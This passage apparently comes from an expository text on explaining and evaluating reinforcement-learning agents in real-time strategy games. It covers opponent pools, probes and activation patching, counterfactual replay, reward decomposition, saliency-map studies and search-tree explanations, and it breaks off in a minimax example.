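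Larger maps may favour written programs. *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (2024) presents LISS, a system that searches for a readable program that plays well. LISS won every game against the neural agent RAISocketAI on a large map but fewer than half on a small one, where RAISocketAI handled individual units better in combat.

### How the pool of opponents shapes the agent

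Huang and colleagues trained their agents only against fixed programs and left self-play for later work. In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. But an agent that only plays its latest copy can cycle through the same strategies and forget how to beat those it no longer meets. For example, if the current copy builds light units, the agent learns to build heavy ones. Its next copy then builds heavy units, so the agent learns to build ranged ones, and after that light ones again.

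A common remedy is to keep a pool of earlier versions. Leenders and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every 200 updates and kept at most eight copies. When a ninth arrived, they removed the one that the agent beat most often. The Gridnet agent from Gym-μRTS stayed in the pool permanently. They gave each opponent a weight of

p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's recent win rate against it. The weight is highest at p = 0.5, so the agent mostly meets opponents of about its own strength. One draw in ten ignored the weights. If the pool held three opponents that the agent beat 50%, 90% and 99% of the time, they would get about 68%, 26% and 6% of the games. The rule also gives little practice against an opponent that nearly always wins, since p = 0.01 has the same weight as p = 0.99.

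Which habits succeed therefore depends on the opponents in the pool. The ordinary PPO agent had trained against TMA and copies of itself, and it won all 100 test games against TMA. In 99 of them, its workers destroyed TMA's barracks and then its base within the first 425 game cycles. It played much the same way against RAISocketAI but lost 98 of 100 games. Someone who had watched only the games against TMA could predict the agent's next attack accurately and still greatly overestimate how good it was.

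### Language models as players

A language model needs a text description of the game. A program could describe the worker from the earlier example as "worker at column 3, row 2, 1 hit point, idle", and add a similar line for every other unit and building. The model's answer then has to be converted into a legal order. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), two language models play a turn-based strategy game on a 13×7 grid. They must write each turn in a fixed format, and the game silently discards any illegal action. A model that makes a mistake about the rules loses that action, and researchers can count such mistakes, whereas masking in Gym-μRTS hides them.

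The MicroRTS AI competition usually allows 100 milliseconds per cycle, which gives a large language model almost no time to write anything. In 2025, it included an informal track for methods that need more time or special equipment. The separate MicroRTS LLM Competition of 2026 scores models from 0 to 100 on each of its two maps and averages the results. CoacAI, one of the strongest of its six standard opponents, came sixth in the ranking by Leenders and colleagues. A perfect score would therefore not mean that a language model plays as well as the best MicroRTS agents.

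A model can also write a program that plays for it. In LLM Skirmish (2026), models write their strategies as code and can revise them between the five rounds of a tournament. An AI system called LLaMEA designed the Planet Wars RTS agent GalacticArmada, which came third in the 2025 competition, according to planet-wars-rts' *IEEE CoG 2025 Results*. TeamTitansV3, which won that competition and another in 2026, combines hand-written rules with simulations of each proposed action's consequences. Lucas (2026), in *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE WCCI 2026*, wrote that human ingenuity and reinforcement learning had achieved the best results so far.

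Language models can also give reasons for their choices. A model might write that it is building a barracks because the enemy has two light units. A researcher can test this reason by removing the light units from the description and asking again many times. If the model still orders a barracks just as often, the stated reason probably had little to do with the choice. Match scores can't show whether it did, and the MicroRTS LLM Competition's leaderboard ranks models only by their results against the six opponents. Reasons are easier to check when the model writes a program, because the conditions for building a barracks are in the code.

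### What a researcher can record

The simplest record is a list of the agent's actions. It shows what the agent did and how often, which is enough to discover that it keeps rebuilding its barracks against Droplet. The list doesn't show how close the agent came to doing something else, or why it keeps rebuilding. Huang and colleagues could only point out that the agent had rarely lost its first barracks before.

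Action probabilities show how close the alternatives were. If an order had a probability of 0.95, no alternative was close, but at 0.35 another order may have been almost as likely. A high probability may only mean that masking left one legal option, so it helps to save the probabilities from before masking too. The probabilities also don't measure confidence that an order will work. PPO training usually discourages the agent from settling on one option by adding a small bonus for spread-out probabilities, as Huang and colleagues did. With Unit Action Simulation, a unit's probabilities can also depend on which units received orders before it.

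Plotting the value estimate over a whole match shows when the predicted reward suddenly fell, and those moments are good places to look for mistakes. The plot doesn't show what caused a drop or which action would have avoided it, because PPO agents like these give one estimate for the whole state and no Q-value for each action. The estimate also doesn't measure the chance of winning. With the rewards in the table above, it can rise because the agent is about to produce several combat units, even if the agent is losing. Some other agents estimate each kind of reward separately, which makes such cases easier to spot.

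A full replay shows both players' actions in context and lets a researcher return to any moment. It normally contains no probabilities or value estimates, so the researcher needs the trained network to recompute them. Many replays can still provide little evidence, because the games may be identical. The 100 games in which the ordinary PPO agent beat TMA contained only six different sequences of play. In the tournament between the 14 programs, Leenders and colleagues found that all repeats were identical in 191 of 520 match-ups, and counted each of those match-ups as one game.

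### Looking inside the network

A researcher can also save the *activations*, the numbers that the network's intermediate layers compute for a given state. In the command-following agent, the middle of the network has 8,192 of them on a 16×16 map. That is too many to interpret one by one, so researchers often train a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether the enemy is about to attack. If the probe predicts well on new matches, the activations contain information about that fact.

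A probe may detect information that the agent doesn't use. It can also pick up something that merely tends to occur with the fact it is meant to detect. The MicroRTS encoding can reveal this second problem because it doesn't distinguish a base with four hit points from one with ten. A probe that seems to tell them apart must be relying on something else, such as nearby enemy soldiers.

To find out whether the agent uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the orders change. One method, *activation patching*, copies activations from one state into the network while it processes another. If copying a few activations from a state with an approaching enemy makes the agent retreat in a quiet state, those activations probably affect its decision to retreat. *Steering* shifts the activations in a chosen direction to make a particular behaviour more likely.

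Few researchers have studied the internals of several agents at once. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability work in that field "anecdotal". Much of the work they cite there either measures each agent's contribution to a team or replaces the agents with simpler models. The more extensive studies of game-playing networks they describe examine chess programs such as AlphaZero and Stockfish. Direct studies of RTS agents' internals therefore seem to have been rare, at least up to early 2025.

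Poupart and colleagues suggest that such methods could help to identify which agents play similar roles, or what agents mean by the messages they send one another, but their paper contains no experiments. They also warn that the methods can produce convincing but false results, and that nobody has a correct explanation to check them against. Small strategy games can help with part of this problem, because the researcher knows the exact state of the game and can check whether a probe is right about it.

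### Counterfactual replay

None of these records shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In a small game, a researcher can find out by experiment:

1. Save the complete state of the match at a decision point, including anything the opponent's program has stored.
2. Force the agent to take a different action.
3. Let both sides play on as usual until the match ends, and repeat this many times.
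4. Do the same with the original action and compare the win rates.

Something has to vary between the repeats, such as random damage or the actions the agent draws from its probabilities, or all 400 runs will be identical.

Suppose an agent bought a second base, and a researcher wants to know whether soldiers would have been better. In this invented example, the agent wins 248 of 400 runs with the base (62%) and 220 of 400 with the soldiers (55%). The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

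√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 400) ≈ 0.035

The gap of 7 percentage points is about two standard errors. If the two purchases were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance a little less than one time in 20. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 13.8 points, so the base was probably better, but perhaps only very slightly. With 100 runs each, the standard error would double, and the same gap would be weak evidence of a difference. A researcher who compares the base with 20 equally good alternatives should expect about one gap this large by chance.

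The result applies to these two players. If the agent rarely had a second base in training, it may use one badly, and a stronger player might win far more often from the same position. Under fog of war, the saved state also includes things the agent couldn't see, so a forced action may do well for reasons the agent had no way of knowing. Even a clear result shows only that the action was good, not why the agent chose it.

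Leenders and colleagues ran a test of this kind with their command-following agent, but they forced a standing command instead of a single action. In training, the agent had learned to follow 16 commands about its economy, the mix and position of its army, and its workers' tasks. The researchers let each game run until the agent had a base, a barracks, at least four workers and a soldier, then gave it either a standard set of commands or the same set with one command changed. The test covered 134 games against three opponents.

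Some commands had a large effect. Against CoacAI, the agent won all eight games when told to produce light units and lost all eight when told to produce heavy ones. If eight wins and eight losses were randomly divided into two groups of eight, a split this clean would occur only about once in 6,400 tries, so a large effect can be clear after a few games. But the command to attack did not move the army forward, and the command to harass the enemy did not send more workers into the enemy's half.

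This was not visible in the training records. The agent had met the conditions for the attack and harassment commands 79% of the time, almost exactly the 80% target. Leenders and colleagues explain that the attack command was mostly given when its conditions were easy to meet. The agent often met the harassment conditions too, although the command sent no extra workers forward. An agent can therefore appear to obey a command that has no effect on it, and this can only be detected by comparing its behavior under a different command in the same situation.

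The matching worked properly only against CoacAI, where all 40 pairs of games were identical up to the change. The other two opponents behave randomly from the start, and only one of 67 pairs against them matched. The comparison for those opponents is closer to an ordinary experiment with different games in each group.

### Measuring how StarCraft agents handle risk

When researchers can't restart a match, they can still compare many finished ones. Amos-Binks and Weber (2023), in *Risk Management*, compared 11,695 replays from a 2020 tournament between 13 programs that play the original StarCraft. They looked at two threats, aircraft and cloaked (invisible) units. Each requires particular defences, since many ground units can't shoot at aircraft and a player can't damage cloaked units without a way to detect them.

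Every 30 seconds of game time, the researchers added up the value of each player's defences against these threats. They define *reaction* as extra spending after a player first sees the threat, and *anticipation* as extra spending before that. A program might build anti-aircraft units eight minutes into every game, whether or not it has seen an aircraft, so they compared the change in games where the threat appeared with the change in games where it didn't. In their simplified example, one player goes from three anti-aircraft units to five after seeing aircraft, while a player who sees none stays at one. The estimated reaction is (5 − 3) − (1 − 1) = 2 units. The full analysis also adjusts for the program, the individual game, the time and the player's total assets.

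On average, the programs reacted to both threats, but it is hard to say how strongly. For cloaked units, the natural logarithm of the value of the defences (plus one, to allow for zeros) rose by an estimated 4.13. Amos-Binks and Weber read this as a 413% increase, but a change in a logarithm approximates a percentage change only when it is small. A rise of 4.13 multiplies the value plus one by about 62. A program that goes from no defences to defences worth 61 points shows this increase, so the figure may largely reflect programs buying their first detector.

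The estimates for aircraft are less certain. The first method gave an increase of 0.30, or about 35%. With the published standard error of 0.25, this result would be statistically insignificant, but the paper marks it as highly significant, which may be a misprint. A second method, which allows reactions to vary more between programs and situations, gave 3.68. Both estimates are positive, but they imply very different amounts of spending.

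The evidence for anticipation comes only from the first method. The second method gave no usable estimate because the programs follow their build orders so precisely that threats tend to appear at the same time in every game, which left too few comparable moments without a threat.

Replay analysis showed that a program called McRave barely reacted to aircraft until very late in the game. The researchers checked this by interviewing its author, who confirmed that the 2020 version didn't build defences against early aircraft and only later switched to an army that could include anti-aircraft units. The researchers had found a real gap in the program's play from replays, without access to its code, but they needed the author to explain the cause.

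## Explaining one decision with reward bars and saliency maps

The agent in the fort game has only four quadrants to attack, so a person can see every option it rejected, but that doesn't explain why it preferred the one it chose. Anderson and colleagues tested two tools that might explain the choice. Reward bars split the agent's estimate for each quadrant into the kinds of gain and loss it expects. Saliency maps highlight the objects that most affect those estimates.

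### Splitting the reward

A Q-value is one number, so points for damaging an enemy fort and penalties for losing a friendly one disappear into the same total. To keep them apart, the designer sorts rewards into types before training. If R_c is the reward of type c, the whole reward is

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

The Q-value then splits in the same way. It is the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … over the ways the game might continue. Each of those rewards is a sum over types, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Grouping the terms by type gives

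Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where Q_c is the expected future reward of type c alone. Researchers call this *reward decomposition*. It works only if every Q_c assumes the same future behaviour, because the agent will have only one future.

Some training methods violate that condition. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents made of several learners, each with its own part of the reward. If every learner uses Q-learning, a common method, on its own, the agent plays worse than it could. Q-learning calculates each learner's values as if the next action will be the best one for that learner's reward. In the fort game, the values for enemy forts would be calculated as if the tank attacks the most valuable target next, and the values for friendly forts as if it makes the attack safest for them. The tank can make only one attack, so the sum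 of these values is too high.

Russell and Zimdars found that the agent does reach the best overall policy if each learner uses SARSA. The name comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. After the agent takes action a in state s, it reaches a new state s′ and selects its next action a′. Every component then uses that same a′ in its update:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

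The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the component for destroying enemy forts has an estimate of 40 for some attack. The attack destroys a fort, which earns 100 points, and the component's estimate for the next attack is 50. The fort-game agent uses α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, so the target is 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 145, and the new estimate is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 145 = 50.5. The other components update at the same step with their own rewards and estimates.

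Researchers first split rewards into components to make learning faster. Each component usually depends on only some features of the state, so it is easier to learn than the total reward (*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022). *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, uses the components to explain why an agent prefers one action to another.

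The fort-game agent has six reward types: enemy forts damaged, enemy forts destroyed, friendly forts damaged, friendly forts destroyed, towns or cities damaged, and towns or cities destroyed. Each type has its own small neural network with 64 hidden units, which takes seven 40×40 images of the map as input. Five images mark where each kind of object is, one shows each object's health, and one shows which side it is on. The agent adds up the six networks' outputs for each quadrant and attacks the quadrant with the highest total.

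The agent trained for 30,000 games. To explore its options, it chose attacks at random nine times in ten at the start and one time in ten by the end. Anderson and colleagues judged that after training it chose well in most situations.

### Two attacks with nearly the same total

Suppose all the towns are friendly and the tank can attack either a large enemy fort or a small one. The large fort hits back harder, so the tank will probably die sooner if it attacks that one. The figures below are invented.

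| Expected future points | Large fort | Small fort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | 110 | 165 | −55 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −10 | −38 | +28 |
| Friendly forts destroyed | −18 | −68 | +50 |
| Towns and cities damaged | −4 | −5 | +1 |
| Towns and cities destroyed | −8 | −10 | +2 |
| **Total** | **130** | **124** | **+6** |

Attacking the small fort would bring 75 more points from enemies than attacking the large one, but lose 81 more from harm to friends. This difference isn't visible in the totals, which are almost the same. The agent attacks the large fort because it expects to do less harm to friends. A person who cares mainly about destroying enemies could now give a clear reason for disagreeing with it.

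*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the difference column a reward difference explanation. For agents with many reward types, Juozapaitis and colleagues also proposed a shorter version, the minimum sufficient explanation, which lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 75, and the two friendly-fort rows together outweigh them (28 + 50 = 78). The short explanation is therefore that the agent attacks the large fort to avoid losing friendly forts.

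Reward bars are faithful in that the agent chooses by adding up these numbers, so the bars contain everything that decided the choice. But they don't show why a network produced −68 for one bar and −18 for another. A bar of −68 could mean an almost certain loss or a small chance of a disaster.

The bars also don't show when the points arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) presents a method that predicts what will happen at each coming step, both after the action the agent chose and after one it rejected. In the example, this could show whether the agent expects to lose its friends soon after attacking the small fort or only much later.

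Another limit is that the designer has to define useful reward types before training begins. If a game rewards only the final win, as Tug of War does, the designer has to find another way to divide the reward.

PPO agents, such as those from Gym-μRTS, have no Q-values to split. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the splitting to the value estimates of actor-critic methods, the family that includes PPO. Designers can use the separate estimates to find out why training fails.

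### How the saliency maps work

A *saliency map* shows which parts of the input most affect the agent's output. Many earlier methods blur or mask a patch of pixels and measure how much the output changes. In the fort game, Anderson and colleagues instead changed a meaningful property of a whole object, such as its size.

| Map | Change to an object |
|---|---|
| Health | Raise its health by 30%, then lower it by 30% |
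| Tank | Remove the tank |
| Friend or enemy | Switch it to the other side |
| Size | Make a big object small, or a small one big |
| City or fort | Turn a city into a fort, or a fort into a city |

The journal version of the study, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, gives the procedure for one map:

1. Pick a bar to explain, such as "enemy forts destroyed" for an attack on the large fort.
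2. Change one property of one object u and leave everything else as it was. Call the new state s′ᵤ.
3. Run the network again and record how far the estimate moved in either direction: Δᵤ = |Q_c(s′ᵤ, a) − Q_c(s, a)|.
4. Repeat for every object that has the property. For health, keep the larger of the two changes.
5. Divide each result by the largest value seen for that reward type and property in 16,855 games, which puts it between 0 and 1.
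6. Colour each object on a scale from black through red, orange and yellow to white.

In the example, the bar for enemy forts destroyed is 110. Switching the large fort to the friendly side might lower it to 10, a change of 100. Raising or lowering the fort's health by 30% might give 116 or 98, so the larger change is 12. If the largest changes on record are 200 for switching sides and 15 for health, the fort scores 100/200 = 0.5 on the map for sides and 12/15 = 0.8 on the map for health. The fort looks brighter on the health map, although changing its health moved the bar only about an eighth as much as switching its side.

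Anderson and colleagues normalised the saliency maps to make them comparable, but an object's brightness is relative to what is usual for the property being mapped. This matters because they asked participants which map was the most important. The maps also omit the direction of the change, so the colour doesn't show whether more health would raise or lower the estimate.

The researchers told participants that the saliency maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This comparison is easy to understand but somewhat misleading, because the network receives the whole game map at once and the colours measure how sensitive one estimate is to one change. Even a large effect on the estimates may not change the decision. If making a fort smaller lowers the estimates for all four quadrants by 50 points, the fort will be bright on every saliency map, but the agent will still attack the same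 quadrant.

### Saliency maps as a source of hypotheses

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and collected 46 claims about game-playing agents' behaviour that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed what it had learned. Only three claims had further experimental evidence. Some of the 46 were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

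Atrey and colleagues then tested three such ideas on Atari agents. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good player opens a tunnel so the ball can hit the bricks from above. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which seemed to support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer on the left and brighter on the right. Its brightness seemed to depend as much on its location as on its being a tunnel.

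Atrey and colleagues ran their other tests on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. They altered the score in four ways, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent then collected less reward, often because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright as before. The map had correctly marked the score as something that affected the agent, but it couldn't show how the agent used the score or when its play would fail.

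An enemy's distance from the player had little to do with its brightness on the saliency map, although nearby enemies seemed brighter, as if the agent had learned to watch for them. Over 1,000 frames, two of the five enemies showed a statistically clear but weak correlation between distance and brightness, in opposite directions. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04.

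Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring what an agent might be doing, but that each idea needs a separate experiment to test it. This seems right, although their experiments covered one kind of agent in two Atari games. Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier study that supports using the maps for exploration. In that study, Atari screens had extra pixels that gave away the right move, and saliency maps helped non-experts notice when agents had come to rely on pixels they should have ignored.

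The fort-game maps avoid part of the criticism because turning a large fort into a small one usually gives a state that could occur in play. Blurring pixels can create an image that the game would never produce, and the network's response to it may mean little. But a single change to a fort can still have several effects. Switching a hostile fort to the friendly side removes a target and also adds a friend that the agent might later harm, so the colour can't show which effect changed the estimate. To test whether the agent chose its attack because of a fort's size, a researcher would have to change the size and see whether the agent attacks a different quadrant.

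### How the study worked

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course and weren't studying computer science. About half studied engineering, and 97 had at least ten hours of experience with RTS games.

Each person saw one of four versions of the software, with 30 to 32 people per version. One version had reward bars, one had saliency maps, one had both, and one showed only the game and the agent's actions. The researchers assigned whole sessions of one to six people to a version, but with 55 sessions this probably made little difference.

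After a 20-minute tutorial, participants went through the agent's 14 decisions. At each one, they:

1. looked at the map and clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack
2. wrote down why
3. saw what the agent did, with the explanation for their group
4. answered questions about the decision and the explanation

Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. They predicted each decision before seeing the explanation for it, so the bars and maps could help only by teaching them how the agent tended to choose. This differs from approving or rejecting an agent's action, where a person would normally see the explanation first.

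At the end, participants described the agent's method in their own words. To get full marks, they had to mention four things: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They earned a few extra points for subtler insights and lost a few for misconceptions. Two researchers, one of whom had helped design the agent, scored a fifth of the answers separately and agreed 90% of the time. One of them then scored the rest.

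### Describing the agent

People who saw both explanations described the agent better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published variance figures imply a gap of about 23 points out of 100. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 31 points, so the two groups still overlapped a lot.

Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, to everyone who didn't. Those who saw bars did better (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence that was not quite significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086).

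According to the study's abstract, people needed the combination to do significantly better than with no explanation, but the results don't show that both tools were necessary. Reward bars alone might have helped too little to detect with about 30 people per group. A significant result for one group and a non-significant result for another also don't show that the two groups differ. The combined version also contained more than the two single versions put together, because people with both tools could open four rows of saliency maps, while people with maps alone saw one.

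Some of the advantage of reward bars may come from how answers were scored. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. That idea was worth 25 points, so it raised the average of people with bars by about 10 points over those without. If scores varied about as much in all four groups, the total gap between people with and without bars was about 14 points. Understanding the agent's goal is useful, but the bars nearly display it, since they show the agent adding up expected points. The study provides weaker evidence that the bars taught people anything beyond what they show directly.

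Saliency maps may have helped participants reach a different insight, that the agent attacked recklessly near the end of its life because it had little left to lose. Fifteen participants described this, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. But about half of all participants had seen the maps, so ten or more of the fifteen would have seen them by chance roughly one time in seven.

Among people who saw no explanation, those with more RTS experience tended to give better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44), but this was not true among those who saw reward bars. The bars may have shown beginners what experienced players could already work out. This is only a guess, because the group without explanations included just five beginners.

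On a standard workload questionnaire, people who saw reward bars also reported moderately higher mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007).

### Predicting the agent's next attack

The results for prediction were much less consistent. Each group, including the one with no explanation, did better than all the others on some decisions.

| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of people with no explanation predicted correctly |
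| 6, 9 and 11 | People with no explanation did best and people with both did worst |
| 3, 4 and 7 | An enemy tank was on the map, and the two groups with reward bars did best |
| 10 and 12 | People with both did best, but no group got more than 25% right |

Most people didn't need an explanation for the easy decisions, such as the fifth map, which had only one enemy. At the sixth decision, one person without an explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Someone who had seen both bars and maps tried to combine the tank's own health, which side each object was on and the other objects' health, and picked the wrong quadrant. The first person's rule happened to work there, but it doesn't describe the agent well in general, because the agent usually prefers healthy targets.

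The agent's treatment of tanks shows what reward bars can add. When an enemy tank threatened a friendly city, many people expected the agent to defend the city, but it attacked a fort instead. It ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. This may be partly because none of the six reward types is specifically about tanks. At the fourth decision, more than three quarters of all participants guessed wrong, and about two thirds of those who guessed right had seen reward bars. One of them explained that destroying an enemy base brings more points than destroying a tank.

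At the tenth and twelfth decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Every participant who had only reward bars got the tenth decision wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. During the session, one participant who had only saliency maps gave up on finding a reason and called the agent "rogue and insane".

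No group's predictions improved over the session. Fourteen decisions may have been too few, and their difficulty varied so much that a small improvement would be hard to see. Still, these explanations didn't make people good at predicting the agent within two hours.

The group with both explanations also took longer at every decision than the extra time for bars and the extra time for maps would together predict. Its members ran out of time 17 times, in about 4% of their decisions, compared with ten times, or less than 1% of decisions, in the other three groups combined. Running out of time was too rare to explain most of their wrong predictions by itself, but they also reported more time pressure than the separate effects of bars and maps would suggest.

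Participants' written reasons suggest that the bars may also have drawn their attention away from the forts and tanks that the agent was about to respond to. Participants who saw bars often predicted the next attack by first imagining what the bars would look like. They did this more than three times per session on average, compared with once for people who had only saliency maps. Among people who saw both, 91% of these imagined explanations involved only the bars. People who had only bars referred to what was currently on the map less often than any other group.

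In 2021, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues looked back on the study in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. They wrote that reward bars had helped prediction more than saliency maps, and that results in every group were highly inconsistent.

### The "paranoia" fault

The agent never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other option, yet its estimates often included large losses of friendly forts, even for attacks on enemies. The researchers called this fault *paranoia*.

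This happened because the SARSA algorithm estimates the value of the policy the agent follows during training, including its random exploratory attacks. Some of those attacks hit friends, so the networks learned to predict such accidents. After training, the agent stopped exploring and the accidents stopped, but the estimates still included them.

This can distort the agent's choices. Suppose two of the four quadrants on every future map contain friendly forts, and attacking one loses 100 points. An agent that acts at random one time in ten will hit a friend at 5% of its decisions, an average loss of five points per decision. With γ = 0.9, surviving for two more decisions adds 5 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 9 points of expected loss. Surviving for ten more adds about 29. Because the expected loss grows the longer the tank survives, the agent may choose an attack that gets the tank killed sooner.

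This could reverse the choice in the earlier example. If all the expected losses of friendly forts came from accidents that will no longer happen, the correct totals would be 158 for the large fort and 230 for the small one. The agent would be attacking the wrong fort, and the reward bars would accurately show the bad estimates behind its decision.

Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the paranoia, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 325 tries, so the evidence that they helped is fairly strong. However, 54 of the 62 people who saw the bars still missed the fault.

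People could also notice the fault without understanding it. One participant thought the agent was afraid of a future map with four friendly forts, where it would have to badly damage its own side. The rules do force the agent to attack a friend on such a map, so some fear would be reasonable. The participant whose description scored highest in the study wrote that the agent gave so much weight to harming allies that it had come to value its own destruction. The bars let people see that these fears were too large, but the researchers had to examine the training algorithm to find out why.

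Designers could reduce the fault by phasing out random attacks well before training ends. Alternatively, they could update every component as if the agent will next take the action with the highest total. This keeps random attacks out of the estimates and, unlike separate Q-learning, makes all six networks assume the same future.

### Later uses of reward bars

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* combines reward bars, which explain single decisions, with summaries of an agent's overall behavior. In a driving task, the researchers checked that an agent with split rewards learned about as well as an ordinary one, since an explanation method is less attractive if it makes the agent worse. The 2025 survey lists several other projects that pair reward decomposition with another method. It also finds that explanations of what an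 agent expects describe future states (16 works) more often than future rewards (10 works).

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that such explanations may help ordinary people understand how an agent's goals affect its choices, but that people need more to act on that understanding. For example, the eight participants who noticed the paranoia could tell that the agent worried too much about its friends, but they could not work out from the bars which future events it was worried about.

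Dodge, Anderson and colleagues interpreted the mixed results differently, suspecting that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no explicit model of the game to explain. The agent had learned how many points to expect from each attack, but it did not predict which states would follow. For their next studies, they built a Tug of War agent that predicts these states and searches through them before acting.

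## Explaining a plan with the agent's own search tree

Before the Tug of War agent buys anything, it predicts how the next minute would go for many possible pairs of purchases by the two players. These predictions form a *search tree*. The current state is the root, each pair of purchases is a branch, and each branch leads to a predicted state with branches of its own. Lam and colleagues used the tree to explain each decision. A person who disagrees with a purchase can look in the tree for the prediction behind it, and can often tell from the game's rules alone whether that prediction is possible.

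### What the agent learns

The agent has three learned parts. A *transition model* takes a state and both players' purchases and predicts the state 30 seconds later. An *action ranker* scores the possible purchases so that the agent can discard most of them. A *state-value function* estimates the chance of winning from a given state. All three use the game's state abstraction, so a person can read every state in the tree.

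The ranker and the state-value function come from the same network. Lam and colleagues first trained agents that choose by Q-value without searching, each against a pool of earlier ones. The best agent's Q-function became the ranker, and the value of a state is the Q-value of the best purchase there:

V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

An error in this network can therefore make the agent discard a good purchase before the search begins, misjudge the states at the end of the search, or both.

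The transition model was trained on finished games, some between trained agents and agents that buy at random, and the rest from the final agent's own training. The games with random buyers probably help because a strong agent seldom makes terrible purchases, so its own games contain few examples of their consequences.

Damage in the game is random, but the model predicts only one next state. Lam and colleagues found this adequate for strong play. A single prediction could still be misleading when a base is close to falling. If a fight destroys the base half the time and otherwise leaves it with 400 health, the model might predict 200 health. That branch would not include the outcome in which the base falls.

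### Dividing the chance of winning

Because Tug of War rewards only the final result, the designers split the reward by how the game ends. The Q-function returns a probability for each way that either player can win. A game ends in only one way, so the probabilities add up to 1, and the agent's chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities for its own wins. Here are two purchases with invented figures, leaving out games that reach the last wave:

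| How the game ends | Marines in the top lane | Banelings in the bottom lane |
|---|---|---|
| Agent destroys the enemy's top base | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Agent destroys the enemy's bottom base | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Enemy destroys the agent's top base | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Enemy destroys the agent's bottom base | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| **Agent's chance of winning** | **0.58** | **0.56** |

The totals are almost equal, but the two purchases lead to opposite plans. With marines, the agent attacks in the top lane and accepts some danger in the bottom one.

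*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) describes a related Tug of War agent that has no search tree. The agent predicts 17 quantities, 12 for the damage each of the three unit types will do to each of the four bases and five for how the game will end. A second network combines these predictions into a Q-value. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, the method calculates how much each difference between their predictions contributes to the gap between their Q-values, and these contributions add up to the full gap.

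In one game it lost, this agent had 1,500 minerals and faced a large attack in the bottom lane, but bought only one baneling building there. The contributions showed that it preferred this to a bigger defence mainly because of the damage it expected banelings to do in the top lane. Lin and colleagues think it had never lost to such an attack in training, where it faced only one opponent. Their method shows what the agent expected over the rest of the game, but doesn't break the forecast into steps a person could check.

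### How the search chooses a purchase

At the root, the planning agent keeps its 20 highest-ranked purchases and ten for the opponent. The transition model predicts a state for each of the 200 combinations. From each of those states, the agent tries five more purchases of its own and three by the opponent. That gives

20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000

final states, each a minute into the future. Counting the 200 states halfway, a single decision involves 3,200 predictions.

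The agent then works backwards by *minimax*. It assumes that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the agent, and picks the purchase whose worst outcome is best. If T(s, a, b) is the state that the model predicts after purchases a and b, the value of a state that isn't at the end of the tree is

V(s) = max_a min_b V(T(s, a, b))

Consider a much smaller tree in which each player has two options at each step. The 16 final states have these invented chances of winning:

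| First purchases | If the agent then attacks | If the agent then defends | Value passed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent top, enemy top | 0.70 or 0.40 | 0.60 or 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Agent top, enemy bottom | 0.80 or 0.62 | 0.66 or 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Agent bottom, enemy top | 0.90 or 0.35 | 0.48 or 0.45 | 0.45 |
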